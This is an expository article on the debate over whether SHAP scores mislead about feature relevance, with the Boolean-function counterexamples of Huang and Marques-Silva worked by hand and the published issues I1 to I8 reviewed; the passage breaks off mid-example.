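# Are Shapley values a sound basis for feature attribution? The Boolean-function counterexamples and the debate over them

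## What do Shapley values and logical rules each say about a single prediction?

The Shapley value, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Machine-learning researchers now use it to explain individual predictions. They treat the input features as the players and the model's output as the payoff, and give each feature a number as its share of the credit. SHAP, a software package that estimates these numbers, is among the most established tools for explaining machine-learning models.

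Other researchers explain a prediction by a short logical rule that guarantees it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the two kinds of explanation on small Boolean functions. They concluded that Shapley values give provably misleading information about which features matter for a prediction. Their argument depends on the exact definitions of both kinds of explanation.

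### Classifiers and instances

A classifier is a function that maps each possible input to a class. Most of the classifiers in this debate are very small. They take m features, each either 0 or 1, and output one of two classes, also 0 or 1. Such a classifier is a Boolean function, and a truth table with 2^m rows describes it completely. For example, a lender's approval rule could output 1 (approve) if the applicant has a steady income (x1 = 1) and no unpaid debts (x2 = 1), and 0 otherwise. This function is x1 AND x2.

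An instance is an input together with the class the classifier predicts for it. The applicant with a steady income and no debts is the input (1,1), with predicted class 1. The explanations discussed here each concern one instance, so a feature may matter a lot for one applicant and not at all for another.

Methods for explaining an instance fall into two broad families. Feature attribution methods, such as SHAP and the older LIME, give every feature a number. LIME fits a simple linear model around the instance and uses its coefficients as the numbers. Feature selection methods pick out a set of features as the reason for the prediction. They include Anchors, which searches for such sets without using the model's internals, and the logic-based methods that Huang and Marques-Silva used as their standard of comparison.

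### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of n players and a function v that gives a worth to every set of players, with worth 0 for the empty set. Game theorists call a set of players a coalition. If all n players cooperate they obtain v(N), where N is the set of them all, and the problem is how to split that amount. The Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

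where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S.

The second bracket is what player i adds by joining S, and the first is a weight. Suppose the players enter a room one by one in random order, with all n! orders equally likely. The weight is the probability that player i finds exactly the members of S already inside, so the Shapley value is the average amount that player i adds on entering. With two players, the empty coalition and the coalition of the other player each have weight 1/2. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two coalitions of one other player has weight 1/6, and the coalition of both others has weight 1/3.

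Shapley's reason for this formula, out of the infinitely many ways to split v(N), was that no other satisfies a short list of axioms:

- Efficiency: the payoffs of all the players add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players receive the same payoff if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- Additivity: if the worth of every coalition in one game is the sum of its worths in two others, each player's payoff is the sum of his payoffs in those two.

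Shapley needed only three axioms. In Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, the efficiency axiom applies to any coalition T for which players outside T never affect the worth of any coalition. It requires the members of T to share exactly v(T). Since T may be the whole set of players, or the whole set minus one null player, this axiom contains both the usual efficiency condition and the null player condition.

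All four axioms constrain how to divide the value of a game that is already defined. To apply the formula to a classifier, someone must first choose how to value each coalition of features.

### The expected-value game

The usual choice is an average. In a game built from a classifier, a coalition is a set of features held at the values they have in the instance while the others vary. Its worth is the classifier's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on those features:

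v(S) = average of f(x) over all inputs x that match the instance on every feature in S.

The average here gives equal weight to every combination of values of the free features. This is the expected-value game, and a feature's SHAP score is its exact Shapley value in that game.

In the textbook definition the empty coalition is worth 0, but here it is worth the classifier's average output over all inputs, which is usually above 0. Subtracting that average from the worth of every coalition fixes this without changing the scores, because the formula uses only differences between worths. Efficiency then means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. This total is positive for a prediction of 1 and negative for a prediction of 0.

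Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) brought the game into machine learning in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits them with introducing Shapley values as a measure of a variable's importance for a single prediction. They used the uniform average because it makes no prior assumption about which feature values are relevant. Their follow-up, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2013), defined a coalition's worth as the model's expected output given the known feature values, for both classification and regression models. It also reported a controlled experiment with 122 participants, whose results suggested that such explanations improved people's understanding of a model.

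Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, later introduced the name SHAP (for "SHapley Additive exPlanations"), released the software, and defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of the model's conditional expectation given the known features. They observed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a constant plus one term for each feature that is present. They then proved that the Shapley value is the only method of this form with three properties: the terms add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets 0, and a feature's term does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the theorem takes the worth of every coalition as given and leaves open how to choose that worth, a limit that matters for the later dispute.

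When all inputs are equally likely, the features are independent, so Lundberg and Lee's conditional expectation equals the plain average above. Their definition then gives the same scores as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's definitions.

An exact Shapley score requires the worth of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each additional feature. The SHAP tool therefore estimates the score, for example by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of coalitions. An error in its output could come from the estimate or from the exact score itself. Huang and Marques-Silva criticise both, but their main examples use exact scores, so sampling error cannot explain the problems in those examples.

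### An easy case

Take the lender's function x1 AND x2 and the approved applicant (1,1). Four coalitions are possible.

| Features held fixed | Inputs that remain | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 1/4 |
| {1} | (1,0), (1,1) | 1/2 |
| {2} | (0,1), (1,1) | 1/2 |
| {1,2} | (1,1) | 1 |

If feature 1 enters first, it raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. If it enters second, it raises the average from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. Its score is the mean of the two gains, 3/8. The two features are interchangeable, so feature 2 also scores 3/8. The scores sum to 3/4, which is the prediction (1) minus the average output (1/4).

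A rule gives much the same result. The values x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 together guarantee approval, and neither does so alone, so both features belong in the rule. Both also have a positive score. If the form also asked for a favourite colour and the classifier didn't use the answer, that feature would add nothing to any coalition. It would be a null player with a score of 0, and a rule without unnecessary conditions would not include it.

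Štrumbelj and Kononenko motivated their method with a slightly harder case, x1 OR x2 at (1,1). Earlier general methods changed one feature at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved. Here, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so those methods gave both features 0, even though the output depends only on these two features. The expected-value game avoids this error because it includes the coalition in which neither value is known. That coalition is worth 3/4, and every other coalition is worth 1. The first feature to enter adds 1/4 and the second adds 0, so each feature adds 1/8 on average over the two orders, which is its Shapley value.

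In their terms, each value on its own contributes 1/4, and the pair has an interaction of −1/4, because knowing both values contributes no more than knowing one. Splitting the interaction equally subtracts 1/8 from each contribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that splitting every interaction equally among its members always yields the Shapley value.

### Rules that guarantee a prediction

The logical approach starts with sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient for an instance if fixing its features at the instance's values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, X is sufficient for an instance with class c if f(x) = c for every input x that matches the instance on the features in X. Much of the literature calls such a set a weak abductive explanation. The set of all features is always sufficient, and adding features to a sufficient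 set keeps it sufficient. The empty set is sufficient only if the classifier always gives the same output. The definitions exclude such classifiers because they would be useless.

In the expected-value game for a Boolean classifier, a coalition is sufficient exactly when its average output equals the predicted class, because an average of zeros and ones can equal that class only if every term does.

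Sufficiency alone makes a poor explanation, because the list of all features would always qualify. An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. It reads as a rule. The single AXp of the approved applicant is {1,2}:

IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 THEN the prediction is 1.

One instance may have several AXps. For example, x1 OR x2 at (1,1) has two, {1} and {2}, because either value alone guarantees the prediction. The basic procedure for finding one AXp starts with all the features, tries removing each in turn, and puts a feature back if the remaining set no longer guarantees the prediction. The order of removal determines which AXp it finds.

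Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, proposed explaining a classification by a minimal set of features whose current state is sufficient for it. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) recounts that other researchers independently arrived at the same notion for classifiers that need not be Boolean. They connected it with abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it, so the explanations are called abductive.

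An AXp explains why the classifier made this prediction, while a contrastive explanation, or CXp, explains why it did not make another. A CXp is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all the other features stay fixed. The approved applicant has two CXps, {1} and {2}, because either losing the income or acquiring a debt would be enough for a refusal. For x1 OR x2 at (1,1), the only CXp is {1,2}, since both values must change before the output does.

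The AXps and CXps trade places in these two examples, which reflects a general relationship between them. Every AXp shares at least one feature with every CXp. Otherwise, one could free all the features in a CXp while keeping an AXp fixed, and the prediction would be both guaranteed and able to change. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved the stronger result that the AXps are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every CXp, and vice versa. The AXps of an instance, taken together, therefore contain the same features as its CXps.

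### Relevant and irrelevant features

A feature is relevant for an instance if it appears in at least one AXp, and irrelevant otherwise. By the overlap result, defining relevance with CXps instead would be equivalent. An irrelevant feature therefore does not appear in any minimal rule for the prediction or in any minimal set of changes that would overturn it.

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also argue that irrelevance is a demanding condition. If a sufficient set contains an irrelevant feature, the set cannot be an AXp, so it must contain a smaller AXp that excludes the feature. Removing an irrelevant feature from a sufficient set therefore always leaves a set that still guarantees the prediction. They invoke Occam's razor to argue that when two sets both guarantee the prediction, there is no reason to prefer the one with the superfluous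 feature.

This definition of relevance is binary. It treats a feature that appears in every AXp the same as one that appears in only one of fifty, so it can't rank relevant features as SHAP scores do. The two methods can still be compared on whether a feature counts at all.

### The selector function

Huang and Marques-Silva make the comparison on a function of three features,

f(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3).

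Feature 1 works as a switch. The output equals x2 when x1 = 1 and x3 when x1 = 0. The instances (1,1,1) and (1,0,1) differ only in the second feature, and their predictions are 1 and 0, respectively. The table lists the outputs that remain possible when certain features are held at their values.

| Features held fixed | Outputs still possible at (1,1,1) | Outputs still possible at (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
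| none | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| {1} | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| {2} | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| {3} | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| {1,2} | only 1 | only 0 |
| {1,3} | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| {2,3} | only 1 | 0 or 1 |
| {1,2,3} | only 1 | only 0 |

A set is sufficient where only one output is left. At (1,1,1) the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {2,3}, so there are two rules:

IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 THEN the prediction is 1.

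IF x2 = 1 AND x3 = 1 THEN the prediction is 1.

The first rule fixes the switch and the feature it points to. The second fixes both features that the switch could point to, so the switch's position no longer matters. Each of the three features appears in at least one rule, so all three are relevant. The CXps are {2} and {1,3}, because the output can change if x2 alone becomes 0, or if the switch flips and x3 becomes 0.

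At (1,0,1) the second route closes. With x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 the position of the switch determines the output, so {2,3} guarantees nothing. The only AXp is {1,2}:

IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 0 THEN the prediction is 0.

The CXps are {1} and {2}. Feature 3 appears in none of these sets and is irrelevant for this instance, although the function depends on x3 when x1 = 0.

### A minimal demand on the scores

Huang and Marques-Silva use relevance to test SHAP scores. The minimum they expect from a measure of importance is that it gives 0 to a feature that no rule uses and a nonzero score to a feature that some rule uses. In support they cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who had written that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" receives a contribution of 0.

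That earlier assurance comes from the null player axiom, which covers features that never change any coalition's average output. Huang and Marques-Silva apply it to features that appear in no minimal rule. For x1 AND x2 and for x1 OR x2 at (1,1), the scores pass the test under either reading. To pass the test for the selector function, feature 3 must score 0 at (1,0,1), and all three features must have nonzero scores at (1,1,1).

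## How can a score contradict the rules?

The selector function fails this test at both instances. At (1,0,1), feature 3 appears in no rule but has a SHAP score of 1/8. At (1,1,1), feature 1 appears in the rule IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 but has a score of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva reported these two scores in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* without the intermediate steps. The function is small enough that we can calculate every score by hand and see where each disagreement comes from.

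### The worth of each coalition

The selector function outputs 1 on four of its eight inputs: (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). In the expected-value game, a coalition's worth is the fraction of inputs with output 1 among those that match the instance on the coalition's features. At (1,0,1), the coalition {3} fixes x3 = 1. Four inputs have x3 = 1, and all but (1,0,1) itself have output 1, so the coalition is worth 3/4.

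| Features held fixed | Remaining inputs with output 1 at (1,0,1) | Worth at (1,0,1) | Remaining inputs with output 1 at (1,1,1) | Worth at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 4 of 8 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
| {2} | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {3} | 3 of 4 | 3/4 | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {1,2} | 0 of 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
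| {2,3} | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 of 1 | 0 | 1 of 1 | 1 |

### The scores at (1,0,1)

The table gives the change that each feature makes at each point of entry. Its score is the weighted average of these changes.

| Feature | Enters first (weight 1/3) | Enters second (weight 1/6 each) | Enters last (weight 1/3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1/4 after 2, −1/4 after 3 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
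| 2 | −1/4 | −1/2 after 1, −1/4 after 3 | −1/2 | −3/8 |
| 3 | +1/4 | 0 after 1, +1/4 after 2 | 0 | +1/8 |

If feature 3 enters first, it raises the average from 1/2 to 3/4. If it enters after feature 2, it raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. In the other two cases it changes nothing. Its score is therefore

1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8.

Features 1 and 2 have negative scores because they move the average output towards the predicted class, 0. The three scores add up to −1/2, which is the prediction (0) minus the average output (1/2), as efficiency requires.

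Feature 3 has the smallest score in absolute value, so ranking by absolute value would still put both relevant features above it. In this example, the scores violate only the requirement that an irrelevant feature get exactly 0.

### The scores at (1,1,1)

The same procedure gives the scores for the other instance, where the prediction is 1.

| Feature | Enters first (weight 1/3) | Enters second (weight 1/6 each) | Enters last (weight 1/3) | Score |
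|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1/4 after 2, −1/4 after 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1/4 | +1/2 after 1, +1/4 after 3 | +1/2 | +3/8 |
| 3 | +1/4 | 0 after 1, +1/4 after 2 | 0 | +1/8 |

The scores add up to 1/2, which is the prediction (1) minus the average output (1/2). In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva list the same three scores for this function, with the features renumbered so that the switch is feature 3.

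All three features are relevant at this instance, but the switch gets a score of 0. Feature 3 gets 1/8, the same score as at (1,0,1), where it is irrelevant.

### Why a feature outside every rule gets credit

Once a coalition guarantees the prediction, its average output equals the predicted class. Fixing another feature can't change that average, so the feature contributes 0, as Huang and Marques-Silva state in part of Proposition 6 of the *Inadequacy* paper. A nonzero score must therefore come from coalitions that do not guarantee the prediction.

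This applies to all features, but relevant and irrelevant features can affect such a coalition differently. When a relevant feature joins the other members of an abductive explanation, the set becomes sufficient to guarantee the prediction, and the average moves all the way to the predicted class. An irrelevant feature never does this, since no sufficient set needs it. Its whole score comes from changing the average in coalitions that leave the prediction open both before and after it joins.

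Feature 3 does this at (1,0,1) when it joins the empty coalition or {2}. Both coalitions leave the switch x1 free, so half of the inputs in each average have x1 = 0, although the instance has x1 = 1. For those inputs the output equals x3, so fixing x3 = 1 raises their average output from 1/2 to 1 and the overall average by 1/4. Fixing x3 has no effect on the inputs with x1 = 1.

Feature 3 therefore adds 1/4 whenever it enters before feature 1, and nothing when it enters later. It enters before feature 1 in half of all orders, so its score is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. This calculation doesn't use the value of x2, so feature 3 has the same score at both instances, which differ only in x2.

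The null player axiom does not prevent this, because feature 3 adds 1/4 to two coalitions and so is not a null player.

The direction of the effect also explains why no rule needs feature 3 at (1,0,1). Changing x3 from 0 to 1 sometimes raises the output from 0 to 1 and never lowers it, so x3 = 1 is the less favourable value for a prediction of 0. If the other fixed values guarantee 0 when x3 = 1, they also guarantee it when x3 = 0, so a minimal rule can leave x3 out. But fixing a feature at its less favourable value still changes the average output when the other fixed values don't already determine the output. In the *Refutation* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva use this asymmetry to construct irrelevant features with nonzero scores.

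Even x1 OR x2 shows the effect, at the instance (0,1). The prediction is 1, and the only rule is IF x2 = 1 THEN the prediction is 1, so feature 1 is irrelevant. The average output is 3/4 across all four inputs but 1/2 across those with x1 = 0. Feature 1 therefore changes the average by −1/4 if it enters first and by 0 if it enters second, and its score is the average of these two changes, −1/8.

### Why a feature in a rule gets none

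A relevant feature completes at least one guarantee, so at least one of its contributions is nonzero. If its score is 0, its other contributions must cancel that one.

At (1,1,1), feature 1 makes the output certain to be 1 when it joins {2}. Before it joins, x2 = 1 is known, but the switch could still select x3, whose value is unknown, so the average output is 3/4. Fixing x1 = 1 selects x2 and raises the average to 1. This increase of 1/4, weighted by 1/6, contributes +1/24 to feature 1's score.

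The opposite happens when feature 1 joins {3}. Now x3 = 1 is known and x2 is not. The average is again 3/4, but fixing x1 = 1 points the switch at the unknown feature. The average falls to 1/2, and the contribution is −1/24. The other two contributions are 0. Before x2 and x3 are known, the switch chooses between two features that are equally likely to be 1. Once both are known to be 1, its position no longer matters. The total is

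0 + 1/24 − 1/24 + 0 = 0.

The cancellation is exact because x2 and x3 have the same value at this instance and play mirrored roles in the function. The *Refutation* paper proves that the same thing happens when a switch chooses between two copies of any non-constant function, provided both copies have the same input values and output 1. Swapping each feature in a coalition for its counterpart in the other copy gives a coalition of the same size, and therefore the same weight. The switch's contributions to the two coalitions are equal and opposite, so they cancel.

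The symmetry breaks at (1,0,1) because x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. Setting the switch to select x2 lowers the average output when x2, x3 or both are known. None of the switch's contributions are positive, and its score is −1/4.

A feature is relevant if it is ever needed in a guarantee. Feature 1 is therefore relevant at (1,1,1) because it completes the guarantee in {1,2}, even though it has a negative effect in {1,3}. The Shapley value instead adds up a feature's positive and negative effects, so a score of 0 can mean either that the feature never changes the average or that it changes the average in both directions by amounts that cancel.

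### Both effects in two features

A classifier with more than two classes can show both effects with only two features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct one in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* with the numeric classes 0, 3 and 4. It outputs 0 at (0,0), 4 at (0,1) and 3 whenever x1 = 1. At the instance (1,1), the only rule is IF x1 = 1 THEN the prediction is 3.

| Features held fixed | Outputs that remain | Average output |
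|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 4, 3, 3 | 5/2 |
| {1} | 3, 3 | 3 |
| {2} | 4, 3 | 7/2 |
| {1,2} | 3 | 3 |

Feature 1, the only feature in the rule, raises the average by 1/2 if it enters first and lowers it by 1/2 if it enters second, so its score is 0. Feature 2, which is irrelevant, raises the average by 1 if it enters first and doesn't change it if it enters second, so its score is 1/2, which is all of the credit.

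In the general formula, feature 2's score is one eighth of the difference between the outputs at (0,1) and (0,0). It depends only on outputs where x1 = 0, although the instance has x1 = 1, so the predicted value of 3 doesn't affect it.

This example is weaker evidence than the selector function if the numbers are only names for classes. An average of arbitrary labels has no clear meaning, and different labels would give different scores. If the class labelled 4 were labelled 5, feature 1 would score −3/8 instead of 0. This objection doesn't apply where the outputs are real quantities. It is also weak against the Boolean examples, where the average is the share of inputs in class 1 and swapping the labels 0 and 1 only reverses the signs of the scores.

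### What the 1/8 reports

The score of feature 3 at (1,0,1) correctly summarizes how the average output behaves. Suppose someone knows the function but not the input, and considers all eight inputs equally likely, so the chance of class 1 is 1/2. They should raise it to 3/4 if they learn only that x3 = 1. Someone who already knows that x2 = 0 should raise it from 1/4 to 1/2 on learning that x3 = 1, and someone who already knows that x1 = 1 should not change it. The score of 1/8 is the average of these changes over the orders in which the features could become known.

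It doesn't measure how feature 3 affects the output once the other values are known. Changing x3 to 0 at (1,0,1) leaves the output at 0. Getting an output of 1 by changing a single feature requires changing x1 or x2.

A defender might say that the positive sign already makes this clear, because the prediction is 0 and a positive score marks a feature that counts against it, so naturally no rule for the prediction includes that feature. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, consider this reply for another function and reject it. They argue that an irrelevant feature plays no role in setting or changing the prediction. Their argument rules out reading the positive score at (1,0,1) to mean that changing x3 would help to overturn the prediction. But it doesn't show that the sign is wrong about averages, since x3 = 1 does make class 1 more likely while the switch is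 unknown.

The critics still consider such scores dangerous in practice. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) again compares exact scores with relevance and calls the resulting ranking of features misleading for human decision makers. This criticism assumes that decision makers want to know which features the prediction needs, rather than how each one shifts an average.

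Marques-Silva and Huang trace the problem to the coalitions. They write that every coalition is acceptable in Shapley's original setting, but that some sets of features should not count in explanation. The selector function supports part of this diagnosis, because all of feature 3's credit at (1,0,1) comes from coalitions that leave the switch free. But excluding every coalition that fails to guarantee the prediction would make every score 0, because the remaining contributions are all 0 by Proposition 6. It would also exclude the cases where a relevant feature completes a guarantee, since the feature does so by joining a coalition that does not yet guarantee the prediction. A repair would have to keep those contributions and remove the ones that change the average without completing a guarantee.

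## What kinds of misleading scores have been identified?

In the *Inadequacy* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva label the selector function's two failures I1 (a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature) and I3 (a score of 0 for a relevant feature). They add two more issues, I2 and I4, which compare an irrelevant feature with a relevant one at the same instance. Later work extended the list to eight issues.

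In the table, s(i) is the SHAP score of feature i, and abs(s(i)) is its absolute value. Ranking means ordering the features by absolute value.

| Issue | Condition | Plain reading | What misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | Some irrelevant i has s(i) ≠ 0 | A feature outside every rule gets credit | Size |
| I2 | Some irrelevant i and relevant j have abs(s(i)) > abs(s(j)) | A feature outside every rule outranks one that a rule uses | Ranking |
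| I3 | Some relevant j has s(j) = 0 | A feature that a rule uses gets no credit | Size |
| I4 | Some irrelevant i has s(i) ≠ 0, and some relevant j has s(j) = 0 | I1 and I3 occur at the same instance | Ranking |
| I5 | Some irrelevant i has abs(s(i)) > abs(s(k)) for every other feature k | A feature outside every rule ranks first | Ranking |
| I6 | Some irrelevant i and relevant j have s(i) × s(j) > 0 | A feature outside every rule has the same sign as one that a rule uses | Sign |
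| I7 | Some irrelevant i and relevant j have abs(s(i)) > abs(s(j)) and s(i) × s(j) > 0 | The same pair of features meets the conditions of I2 and I6 | Ranking and sign |
| I8 | Every relevant j has s(j) = 0, and every irrelevant i has s(i) ≠ 0 | All the credit goes to features outside every rule | Ranking |

The numbering is the same throughout the literature, though not every paper uses the whole list. The *Inadequacy* paper of February 2023 covers I1 to I4. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, from July of that year, Marques-Silva and Huang list I1 to I7. The *Refutation* paper of September, by Huang and Marques-Silva, uses only I1 to I5, and I8 followed in 2024. The one error is in the results section of the *Inadequacy* paper, which describes I4 as I1 and I2 together, although the paper defines it as I1 and I3 together. Any instance with I2 also has I1, so that description would make I4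 identical to I2.

### Is a nonzero score harmless if the feature ranks last?

In an objection to their own first issue, Huang and Marques-Silva write that an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score might be acceptable as long as its score is the smallest in absolute value. Someone reading the ranking from the top would still see the relevant features first.

The example of I1 in the *Refutation* paper fits this objection well. The function is x1 AND (x2 OR x3), and the instance is (0,0,1), with prediction 0. The only rule is IF x1 = 0 THEN the prediction is 0, so features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. The scores are −5/12 for feature 1, −1/24 for feature 2 and 1/12 for feature 3. Both irrelevant features get nonzero scores, but feature 1's score is five times the next largest in absolute value, so the ranking still puts the relevant feature first.

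The objection is also consistent with the critics' own view of users. They compare the SHAP tool's ordering of features with the ordering given by exact scores, because they say the order is what matters to a human decision maker, and by that standard I1 alone does no damage.

Marques-Silva and Huang answer with I2, in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. A search of all four-feature Boolean functions found that more than half have at least one instance where this happens. They also object to I1 itself, because a nonzero score can lead people to analyse a feature that doesn't matter. This argument has some force even when the order is correct, since a ranking doesn't mark where the relevant features end. A fixed cut-off wouldn't help either, because feature 3 of the selector function scores 1/8 at both instances but is relevant at only one of them.

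### A relevant feature ranked below an irrelevant one

I4 shows how two errors of size can produce an error of ranking. If a relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant feature doesn't, the irrelevant one must rank higher. The *Refutation* paper gives a function of four features in which this happens:

- If x3 = 0, the output is x1 AND x2.
- If x3 = 1 and x4 = 0, the output is x1.
- If x3 = 1 and x4 = 1, the output is x2.

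The instance is (0,0,1,1), with prediction 0. It has two rules:

IF x1 = 0 AND x2 = 0 THEN the prediction is 0.

IF x2 = 0 AND x4 = 1 THEN the prediction is 0.

The first rule works because all three possible outputs are 0 when x1 and x2 are both 0. The second rule works because x4 = 1 excludes the case where the output is x1, and x2 = 0 makes the other two outputs 0. Features 1, 2 and 4 are therefore relevant, and feature 3 is irrelevant.

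The function outputs 1 on six of its 16 inputs. The worths of the coalitions in the expected-value game are as follows.

| Number of features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 |
| 1 | {1}: 1/8, {2}: 1/8, {3}: 1/2, {4}: 3/8 |
| 2 | {1,2}: 0, {1,3}: 1/4, {1,4}: 1/4, {2,3}: 1/4, {2,4}: 0, {3,4}: 1/2 |
| 3 | {1,2,3}: 0, {1,2,4}: 0, {1,3,4}: 1/2, {2,3,4}: 0 |
| 4 | 0 |

With four players, the Shapley weight is 1/4 for entering first or last and 1/12 for each coalition of one or two features.

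| Feature | Enters first (weight 1/4) | Enters second (weight 1/12 each) | Enters third (weight 1/12 each) | Enters last (weight 1/4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/4 | −1/8 after 2, −1/4 after 3, −1/8 after 4 | −1/4 after 2 and 3, otherwise 0 | 0 | −1/8 |
| 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 after 1, −1/4 after 3, −3/8 after 4 | −1/4 after 1 and 3, −1/4 after 1 and 4, −1/2 after 3 and 4 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
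| 3 | +1/8 | +1/8 after 1, 2 or 4 | +1/4 after 1 and 4, otherwise 0 | 0 | +1/12 |
| 4 | 0 | +1/8 after 1, −1/8 after 2, 0 after 3 | +1/4 after 1 and 3, −1/4 after 2 and 3, 0 after 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to −3/8, the prediction (0) minus the average output (3/8), and they match the rounded values in the paper.

Both mechanisms from the selector function occur here. Feature 4 is a switch whose contributions cancel. Feature 3 is fixed at the value less favourable to a prediction of 0, because if x3 were 0, the output could be 1 only if x1 and x2 were both 1.

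The resulting order is 2, 1, 3, 4. The error is at the bottom of the ranking, where feature 3 comes above feature 4. A defender could call feature 4 marginal, since it appears in only one of the two rules and changing x4 alone leaves the prediction at 0. But changing x1 and x4 together makes the prediction 1, and no minimal set of changes that does this includes x3.

### An irrelevant feature ranked first

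The example of I5 is harder to dismiss. Huang and Marques-Silva define a function that outputs 1 exactly when x4 = 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1. At (1,1,1,1), three of them are 1, so the prediction is 0. The only rule is

IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 AND x3 = 1 THEN the prediction is 0.

Changing any one of these three values turns the output to 1, so {1}, {2} and {3} are the CXps. The output can be 1 only if x4 = 1, so changing x4 leaves the output at 0, whether or not other features change too. Feature 4 is therefore irrelevant.

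Features 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so a coalition's worth depends only on how many of them it contains and whether it contains feature 4.

| How many of features 1, 2 and 3 are fixed | Average output with x4 free | Average output with x4 = 1 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Fixing x4 = 1 doubles the average in every row, because the inputs with x4 = 0 all have output 0. Feature 4 is equally likely to enter after zero, one, two or three of the others, so its score is the plain average of the four increases:

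1/4 × (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0) = 11/64.

The four scores must add up to −3/16, the prediction minus the average output. The irrelevant feature scores 11/64 (about 0.172), so the relevant features, 1, 2 and 3, must total −23/64. By symmetry, each of them scores a third of that, −23/192 (about −0.120).

The table also shows why the relevant features score so low. Each of them raises the average if it is the first of the three to enter, changes nothing if it is second, and lowers the average if it is last. Feature 4 raises the average whenever the prediction is not yet determined. The three relevant features together get about twice as much credit as feature 4, but a ranking of single features puts feature 4 first.

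Here all three relevant features are necessary, which in this literature means that they appear in every AXp. Changing any one of them alone can also change the prediction.

The same pattern appears in the other two papers. The decision tree in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, by Marques-Silva and Huang, outputs 1 when x1 = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. The instance is (0,0,0,0). Swapping 0 and 1 in every input and renumbering the features turns this tree into the function above. The *Inadequacy* paper swaps the two classes, and Huang and Marques-Silva report Shapley values of −0.17188 for the irrelevant feature and 0.11979 for the others. These are three forms of one counterexample, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

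### Can the sign separate the two groups?

In both four-feature examples, the irrelevant feature is the only one with a positive score. A user might hope to correct the ranking by ignoring positive scores when the prediction is 0 and negative scores when it is 1.

This filter fails on I6. At (0,0,1), the function x1 AND (x2 OR x3) gives the irrelevant feature 2 a score of −1/24, with the same sign as the relevant feature 1. While x1 is unknown, x2 = 0 makes an output of 0 more likely. But because x3 = 1 here, adding x2 = 0 to a set of fixed values never turns it into one that guarantees that output. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that the sign of a score does not directly indicate whether a feature is relevant.

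I6 is a weak complaint on its own, since the ranking in this example is still correct. I7 is more serious because the irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign. The critics found such cases among the four-feature Boolean functions, but changing the earlier two-feature example with numeric classes gives a case that is easier to check. The output becomes 0 at (0,0), 5 at (0,1) and 4 whenever x1 = 1. At (1,1), the only rule is IF x1 = 1 THEN the prediction is 4.

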